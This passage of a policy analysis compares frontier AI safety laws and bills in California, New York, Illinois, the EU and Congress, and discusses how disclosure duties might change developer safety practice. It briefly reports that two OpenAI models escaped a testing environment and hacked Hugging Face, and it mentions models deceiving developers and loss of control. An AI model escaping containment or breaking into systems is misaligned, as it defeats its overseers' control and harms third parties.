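Most of the other amendments reduced who must disclose, how much the public can see, or who can check it. For example, lawmakers removed models below the computing threshold from the bill, along with the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers. They also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. The committee's list does not include the removal of any duty to take reasonable care, so the negotiations over SB 53 seem to have weakened a bill that was already about disclosure. New York's legislature turned a stricter law into a disclosure law by repealing, among other things, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

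### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois use California's structure, including a developer's duty to comply with the framework it writes. The table compares the final versions, using the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028 |
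| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten topics | How the developer "approaches" the same ten topics |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
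| Agency can add disclosure requirements by rule | No | Yes | No such power in the act |
| Duties a company can meet by following a designated federal standard | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Any duty in the act |

New York's most useful addition may be the words "in detail". The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists them among the protections that go beyond California's. A framework that promised only "appropriate safeguards" might satisfy California, but New York's attorney general could argue that it was not detailed enough to comply. Detail matters because a standard that a company sets for itself is enforceable only if it is definite. But New York does not specify what the details should be, so a company could still describe a very high threshold in great detail.

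A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the act gives the regulator no power to refuse a statement because the company's models are dangerous. Illinois has a nearly identical requirement.

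New York's regulator, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules. California gives its agency no similar power, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes. The New York act specifically allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. This could fill a gap, because all three states require a report to give only basic facts about the incident, not its cause or what the company did to prevent another. The office probably could not use this power to set a maximum level of risk, because its rules must implement the act, which sets no such level.

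Illinois's main addition is the audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit makes it much more likely that someone will notice when a company breaks its own promises. However, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which does not require a good framework. An auditor could recommend better compliance procedures but has no statutory standard for deciding that a threshold is too high.

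Illinois's approach to federal standards could eventually matter more than its audit requirement. Following a designated federal standard can count as compliance with the whole Illinois act, whereas in California and New York it can replace only the state's incident reporting rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois, unlike the other two states, also requires the federal standard to mandate audits at least as rigorous as its own.

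### Conflicting accounts of dates and audits

Several summaries give the wrong dates for Illinois or describe an audit duty that New York no longer has. For Illinois, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, while LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives January 1, 2027. The dates differ because section 99 of the statute brings the act into force on that date, but section 10 delays the framework and the audit by a year.

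The remaining duties, which include transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and the ban on false statements, have no later date, so they start in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine gets the two delayed duties right in its opening summary. But a later sentence begins with the 2028 date and then also lists transparency and incident reports, which could lead a company to start complying a year late.

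New York's RAISE Act does not require audits, though an earlier version did. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) correctly described its annual audit requirement. In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the article containing that requirement with one that has no audit clause, as Cooley explains. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audit obligations and an effective date of July 1, 2027, but the final statute has neither.

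New York may yet require outside audits. On May 15, 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) that would require an outside verifier to check each year whether each large developer had complied with its framework and to identify where the framework needed more clarity or detail. The bill would be unnecessary if the RAISE Act already required an audit.

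### How accurate is "disclosure-only"?

The California and New York acts go beyond disclosure because they also enforce the restrictions in a company's own framework. If a company goes ahead with a release that its framework forbids, the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that anyone lied or missed a deadline. The acts are often called disclosure or transparency laws, and Cooley writes that they focus on transparency and reporting and do not impose prescriptive restrictions on deployment. That is accurate as long as "prescriptive" means that the state writes the restriction.

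The label "disclosure-only" is therefore slightly wrong, because a company can also be punished for breaking the promises in its framework. How much this adds to disclosure depends on what each company promises. A developer that promises not to release a model until outside evaluators approve it has accepted a serious legal constraint, at least until it changes its framework, while one that promises only to "consider" the evaluators' views has accepted almost no constraint.

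Under all three laws, the developer decides how safe a model must be, so the disclosure label is accurate on this point. An attorney general who believes that a company's threshold for biological weapons is recklessly high has no case under any of the three acts if the company has published the threshold, kept to it and reported its test results truthfully.

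## Which laws and bills require care itself?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate the risk of large-scale harm, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. American legislators have tried several times to impose a similar duty. California's governor vetoed one attempt in 2024, and New York's legislature passed another and then repealed it. Congress has several more proposals before it, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to *United States*, an overview of the new requirements by Tam, a lawyer.

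### California's vetoed duty of reasonable care

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the shutdown requirement covered only models the company directly controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded.

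The bill's central duty required developers, before releasing a model, to test whether it could cause a critical harm and to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. A separate clause prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the change to "reasonable care" brought the bill closer to ordinary negligence law.

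SB 1047 also told judges what to weigh when deciding whether a developer had been careful enough:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models;
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive, so a developer could have followed a lax protocol perfectly and still lost in court. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer complies by following its framework, even a lax one.

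If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million. A careless release that had not yet endangered anyone would probably not have led to this penalty, but the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction.

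Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that didn't cover them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any solution should draw on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

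The objection about size applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties. The complaint about basic functions is also weak against a duty of reasonable care, which requires few precautions when the risk is low. Newsom's request for evidence was more substantial, and it led to the California Report and then to SB 53. But he did not argue anywhere in his message that reasonable care was too vague to enforce. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

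### New York's repealed ban on unreasonable risk

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. These companies also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment.

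A ban on unreasonable risk can be stricter than a duty to take care. A developer might run every sensible test, add every known safeguard, and still have a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Despite taking care, the developer could not lawfully release the model in New York unless it could show that the remaining risk was reasonable, perhaps because the same help was already available elsewhere.

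The June text also limited a developer's responsibility for harm that other people caused by misusing its model. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. A judge would ask similar questions in a negligence case.

The amendments Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the ban and the duty to install safeguards, and put California's system in their place. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

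### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights in the EU. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
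- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Apart from incident reporting, these duties govern conduct. They also cover more dangers than the American laws, which address weapons, hacking and loss of control. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model unusually good at manipulating voters would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, but its provider might have to mitigate that danger in Europe.

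Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Much of the detail comes from a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the Safety and Security chapter, or else must show it by some other adequate means.

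Under the chapter, a company identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, tests the model and estimates how serious each risk is. It then compares the results with risk acceptance criteria it wrote in advance. The criteria normally divide each risk into tiers by what the model can do, such as how much help it gives a novice trying to make a weapon. They must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, or else withhold or withdraw the model.

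The company sends its safety framework, which contains the criteria, and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The report is usually sent by the time the model reaches the European market, and it must justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office normally receives both documents without redactions, while the public may see only a summary. The company must also file initial incident reports within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

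### Due diligence or supervised self-regulation?

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict access to a model and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The limit is whichever amount is higher, so a company with €40 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

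The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change this enforcement date. According to Help Net Security, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product. Those rules concern particular uses of AI and are separate from Article 55. The original Act gave providers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

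The EU's AI Office has begun enforcing the AI Act by requesting information from companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to August 29, 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. One set of requests concerned security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

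Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has been too passive. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, Benifei complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

Article 55 imposes a due diligence duty. It names a kind of harm, requires the provider to reduce it, and lets someone outside the company judge whether the provider did enough. The Code looks more like supervised self-regulation, because each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies will face a real standard of care if the AI Office rejects weak thresholds, but if it accepts any threshold that comes with a plausible explanation, the European duty will in practice resemble California's, though the European regulator will be better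 informed.

The Commission has the power to do the latter. In the earlier example, a developer added no safeguards against hospital hacking because its own threshold covered only power grids. If it reported truthfully, it broke no rule in California. The Commission could argue that the threshold was inadequate because the developer knew about a serious danger and left it unmitigated, and it could order safeguards or restrict the model. Until the Commission publishes such a decision, outsiders cannot tell how strict the European standard is.

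### The FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy

The most developed U.S. federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to the legal research organization LawAI. Trahan has written that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that the bill went to committee on July 23.

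The bill copies much of SB 53, including the duty to follow a self-written framework, but a violation can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each day it continues. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill also gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. None of the three state laws gives an official comparable power over a framework's substance, and strict federal requirements could close part of the gap left by letting developers set their own standards.

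A higher tier of "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed independent verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, not just whether it kept its promises. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this the bill's main strength, because verifiers can adjust their methods as the technology changes while technical standards in a statute would go out of date.

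The verifier's benchmark is more lenient than it looks, because the bill treats mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Negligence law usually applies a different test, which the American judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

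Suppose a model offers $100 billion in expected benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. A $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could skip the safeguard, since $100 billion is far more than $5 billion. Skipping it would be careless under Hand's formula, because $50 million would prevent an expected loss of $2.5 billion. The more useful a model is, the less mitigation the federal test requires. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count, so profits for the developer's customers could offset dangers to people who never use the model.

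The consequences of failing the test are limited too. When a verifier finds a deficiency, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The government receives the findings, and a redacted version goes on the developer's website. Penalties apply to a developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access, omits a required report or misstates the facts. No penalty clearly applies to a developer that leaves the risk as it was. The licensing rules allow for this situation. A verifier whose client turns out to be unsafe can keep its license if it shows that it recommended adequate fixes and the client did not make them. The Under Secretary's regulations may cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the bill does not list failing to take that action among the violations.

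The FRONTIER Act would therefore require the largest companies to obtain and publish an independent judgment of their care, but would impose little duty to act on it. However, if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals possible. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

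The emergency power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the power could cover a model that presents a material risk today even if any disaster were years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean something more. It could apply for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. It could later challenge a final order in federal court.

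### Preemption and the competing bills

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. The sponsors plainly intend to displace existing state laws as well, although the word "new" might suggest that those laws would survive.

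The text of the FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for this preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a three-year limit on state laws about how companies build AI models, but that limit is from the June draft.

All three subjects of the preemption clause concern disclosure or checking, so the clause does not obviously cover a state law that requires reasonable care in releasing a model but no reports or audits. Congress could therefore override California's disclosure law and leave the state free to pass a version of the duty that Newsom vetoed. Developers would surely contest this, and could point out that the bill lets states regulate the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on developers about training or release. But this condition appears in a list of things that states may still do, and the ban itself does not mention a duty of care. The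 bill also preserves generally applicable laws, which should include negligence.

The bill has weaknesses even for people who accept preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's protections for employees would probably remain in force, because they cover what workers may report, not what developers must disclose.

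Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people). Federal law would then set a minimum, and a state could add a duty of care without arguing over the wording of section 9. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan may proceed without him, since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. H.R. 9925 itself will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

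*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so it is not yet clear whether a regulator could enforce the duty before harm occurred.

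In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and would set "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the request of the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then outlined stronger measures on November 30, including mandatory safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before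 advancing its models further.

| | Duty on conduct | Who judges the precautions | Power over a dangerous model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | A court, if the attorney general sues | Court injunction | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Install appropriate safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | A court, if the attorney general sues | Court injunction | Duty removed in March 2026 |
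| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The European Commission, subject to review by EU courts | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Follow the company's own framework, within federal minimum requirements | A licensed verifier, for the largest companies | Emergency order | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
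| Senate draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Not yet known | Government can block release | No published text |

### Should the law gather evidence first or require care now?

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for frontier AI. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors defend SB 53 with the California Report's argument that early laws should generate evidence for later ones. They call the law a critical first step that should not be the last. They expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before allowing its deployment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

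The opposing view is that courts have long applied reasonableness to new technologies without waiting for a legislature to define it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a classic American case from 1932, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. They had no working radio receivers and missed the weather reports that would have sent them back to port. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, and no statute required them. The court, in an opinion by Learned Hand, still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

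The argument for waiting for evidence is strong against detailed rules. A list of required safety tests written into a statute in 2024 would be badly out of date now. But a duty of reasonable care contains no such list, so a legislature can enact it before the science is settled. The American Enterprise Institute's objection to prescriptive rules is therefore weaker against SB 1047's main duty, or Article 55, than against a fixed list of tests.

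*The T.J. Hooper* has limits as a precedent, though. Radios were cheap, and everyone knew they worked. Nobody has a comparable device for stopping a capable model from deceiving its developer, and if a judge in 2026 had to decide what reasonable care against loss of control requires, experts would disagree about almost everything. Courts also refined negligence law through thousands of accidents, while these laws are meant to prevent the first catastrophe. A regulator could easily approve a dangerous model, or block one that would have helped hospitals find and fix flaws in their software.

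The evidence also varies between risks. A developer does not need new science to know that it should protect its model weights from theft, or that it should not ignore its own finding that a model can hack into hospitals. For loss of control, a duty of care might require little more than testing, monitoring and caution until researchers find better safeguards. The claim that no standard of care can yet be written is therefore fairly persuasive for the least understood dangers but weak for the rest.

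The evidence-first approach also has no defined end. SB 53 requires the state to reconsider the law's definitions every year, but it does not add a duty of care once enough evidence exists. Newsom asked for evidence in 2024. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors were describing once-hypothetical risks as serious and documented, yet all three states still let the company decide how much danger is acceptable. Critics of disclosure are right that this is the most important choice, and that publishing it leaves it with the company. Supporters can answer that the company understands its model better than any official does. That supports letting the company propose a threshold, as the European Code does, but it doesn't justify denying everyone else the power to reject it.

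OpenAI has given supporters of duties about conduct a new argument. It had lobbied against SB 53, but a year later, in August 2026, it asked California to go beyond reporting duties. Its models had hacked Hugging Face the month before. Under its proposal, companies would have to monitor new models in training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

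A company has reasons to recommend rules it already follows. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements could create a regulatory "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, but might still be necessary. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused great cost and delays to its research. The moat objection is weaker while the requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because most start-ups would be exempt, but it would become stronger if California lowered that threshold.

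Even so, the proposal shows that a legislature could write at least one specific duty about conduct today, in terms that a leading developer considers workable. Monitoring would also cover the period before release, when a model can already do damage. But without a further duty to respond, a company whose monitors caught a model breaking into someone else's computers could record the intrusion and carry on training.

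## How could disclosure change safety practice without liability for harm?

Disclosure can make a developer safer without new liability for harm, but only if someone responds to it in a way the company cares about. Customers could leave, employees could expose a broken promise, or rivals could copy a good safeguard. Managers could discover a gap while drafting the disclosure, and legislators could learn enough to pass a stricter law. Stanford Law School traces this theory through securities, environmental and consumer law, and doubts that it suits a technology that could cause mass casualties.

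### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eighteen disclosure policies and described how such a policy works as an "action cycle":

1. An organization publishes facts that it would otherwise have kept to itself.
2. Readers take in the facts and change what they do.
3. The organization notices the change.
4. It alters its practices in response.

Disclosure can change people's behavior without achieving its purpose. For example, a nutrition label could lead shoppers to switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease.

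Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when they value it, understand it, and receive it at the moment they make a decision. Restaurants in Los Angeles County must display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade before they enter, know what it means, and can choose another restaurant. A frontier AI framework, by contrast, is a technical document on a company's website, and few people choosing a chatbot will open it.

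Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) are more pessimistic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue that disclosure succeeds only if a long series of unlikely steps all go right: lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must assemble and present them properly, and readers must find, understand and use them. If five independent steps each had an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all five would succeed would be only 33 percent.

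Their critique is mainly about standard forms for ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision, such as whether to take out a mortgage or have surgery. The likely readers of AI frameworks are few and often expert, so illiteracy and information overload matter much less. But these readers still need a reason to act and some power over the company.

### Customers and investors

To make AI safer, customers buying access to a model would have to read several developers' safety frameworks, work out which developer is more careful, and buy from that developer even if its model is more expensive or weaker. The main obstacle is that most of the danger falls on other people. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade for hygiene may get food poisoning, but a software company that buys a coding model bears almost none of the risk that another user will build a pathogen with it.

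Banks and hospitals have more at stake because hackers could use AI against them. But a hospital that buys from the most careful developer can still be attacked by criminals using a model from the least careful one. Switching developers protects the hospital only from dangers in the product it buys, such as a model that escapes control inside the hospital's own network.

Customers would also struggle to compare developers. Fung and colleagues say disclosure works best when people agree on how to measure the problem, and no agreed measure exists for catastrophic AI risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests. A trusted outside group could turn the documents into a simple rating, much as brokers and analysts interpret company accounts for investors. That would make comparison easier, but customers would still have little reason to pay for other people's safety.

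Investors read more carefully, or pay analysts to do so, but they respond to threats to the value of their shares. They can lose no more than they invested, however many people a disaster harms, and they profit if the company releases models faster than its rivals. A disclosed danger should therefore worry them mostly if it could lead to fines, a ban or lost customers. A pension fund that owns shares across the economy has a broader interest, because a catastrophe would also damage its other holdings. But if the founders control most of the votes, the fund can do little except complain or sell.

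### Why silence should reveal bad firms

Economists have a well-known argument that good companies will disclose their quality even if no law requires it. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) credit this result, known as unraveling, to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose three developers sell models that differ only in safety. Customers who knew how safe each model was would pay $90 for A's, $60 for B's and $30 for C's. If all three developers stay silent, customers cannot tell the models apart and pay the average, $60. A can do better by proving its model's safety and charging $90. Customers then know that a silent developer must be B or C, so they pay only $45, the average of $60 and $30. Now B gains by disclosing and charging $60. Customers can then infer that C, the only developer still silent, has the least safe model, and they pay $30 for it.

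If this worked in practice, disclosure laws would be unnecessary. It fails under several conditions that are common in AI:

- **Disclosure is costly.** Suppose proving safety costs $20 per customer. A still discloses, because it keeps $70. B would keep only $40 after disclosing, so it stays silent and charges $45. C can then hide behind B and charge $45 for a model worth $30.
- **Customers cannot verify the claims.** C can say that it is as safe as A, so customers ignore all such claims and pay everyone $60. A ban on false statements could help by making A's claim more believable, provided customers expect the state to catch liars.
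- **The harm falls on third parties.** Suppose customers care only about what a model can do for them and would pay $60 for any of the three. A earns nothing by proving its safety, so even a $1 cost is enough to keep it silent.

The third-party problem matters most for catastrophic risk, because mandatory disclosure does not solve it. A law can make all three developers disclose truthfully, but C has no commercial reason to improve if customers still pay $60 for each model.

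People may also fail to treat silence as a sign of bad news. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players who relied on those disclosures were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Unlike customers who buy lunch every day, people judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened get no such feedback.

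Every company in an industry can have a reason not to disclose its products' risks. Dranove and Jin explain that cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes. Similarly, an AI developer that advertises how rarely its model helps terrorists reminds the public that models can help terrorists.

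A duty to publish test results stops companies from withholding them, but Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that it may also lead companies to run fewer tests if tests are expensive. A drug company, for example, might study side effects less if it had to reveal everything it found. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework describing their tests. But developers decide how rigorous those tests are, so they can choose easy ones that produce no embarrassing results.

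### Employees and journalists

A published safety framework can make it possible for one well-informed reader to expose a broken promise. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test its models for biological-weapons knowledge before each release, and an engineer there knows that it skipped the test. She only has to show a journalist or an official that the company broke its promise, whereas without the framework she would have to persuade them that the test was necessary.

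Organized groups can play a similar role from outside. Since 1975, American banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending. Few mortgage applicants look at these data, according to Fung and colleagues, but community groups used them to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate better practices. Journalists and researchers could do the same with AI by comparing a developer's framework with the transparency report for its latest model.

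This route depends on someone knowing what the company did. Outsiders cannot see a skipped test or an internal argument over a release date, so an employee has to tell them. SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation, but an employee may still fear losing friends, future jobs or valuable shares. Employees can also hold the company only to promises it chose to make, and those promises must be specific enough for an employee to show that the company broke them.

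### Rivals

Safety staff at competing companies are probably the best judges of a developer's safety framework, because they work on the same problems and can tell a serious test from a weak one. SB 53 gives them a reason to read competitors' frameworks, because it requires each large developer to describe how it builds industry best practices into its own. A researcher who wants her company to adopt a new test can tell her managers that three competitors already use it, and they may well agree if the test is inexpensive to run.

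Precautions that take a lot of money or time are harder to spread this way. If one developer delays each release by a month to test its safeguards and learns that a rival takes a week, its executives might pressure the rival to take longer. But they might also cut their own testing to a week, in which case disclosure would lower the industry's standard.

Competitors' safety teams can shame a company into changing its practices only if its customers, employees or regulators share their disapproval.

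### Managers

Writing a disclosure can change a company before anyone outside reads it. In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Wharton School professor Eric Orts argues against Ben-Shahar and Schneider that a duty to report can lead a firm to examine itself, and he gives mandatory greenhouse gas reporting as an example. An AI developer that has to describe its response to a safety incident might discover that nobody on duty at night has the authority to shut a model down.

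Disclosure could change safety practice most directly through the people who write the document, because they can also fix the problem. Fung and colleagues suggest strengthening this effect by requiring chief executives to certify the information, which would make them more likely to keep track of its consequences.

Requiring a company to disclose a safety framework does not change its practice if lawyers write the framework and the engineers carry on as before. A leading laboratory with a large safety team may already understand its risks and learn almost nothing from writing one, while a newer developer could learn a lot. Even when a company discovers a danger this way, its managers may not have the money or time to deal with it.

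AI executives may feel that they have done their duty once they have published a risk. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest can feel morally freer to exaggerate. That research concerned personal advice, so it is only suggestive for AI executives.

### Government

Officials and legislators can use disclosures to write rules that no company would adopt alone. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) reports that when early mortgage data suggested discrimination, Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act, which lets regulators consider a bank's lending record when it asks to merge with another bank. Dranove and Jin note that a 2000 law required disclosure of cars' rollover risks, and that minimum performance standards followed in 2005.

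Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reports to help by alerting agencies to harms they already have the power to address and by showing where the government needs new powers. The prospect of a stricter law can also influence companies before the law passes. Fung and colleagues say that chemical companies reduced toxic pollution after a disclosure law partly because they wanted to avoid tougher rules.

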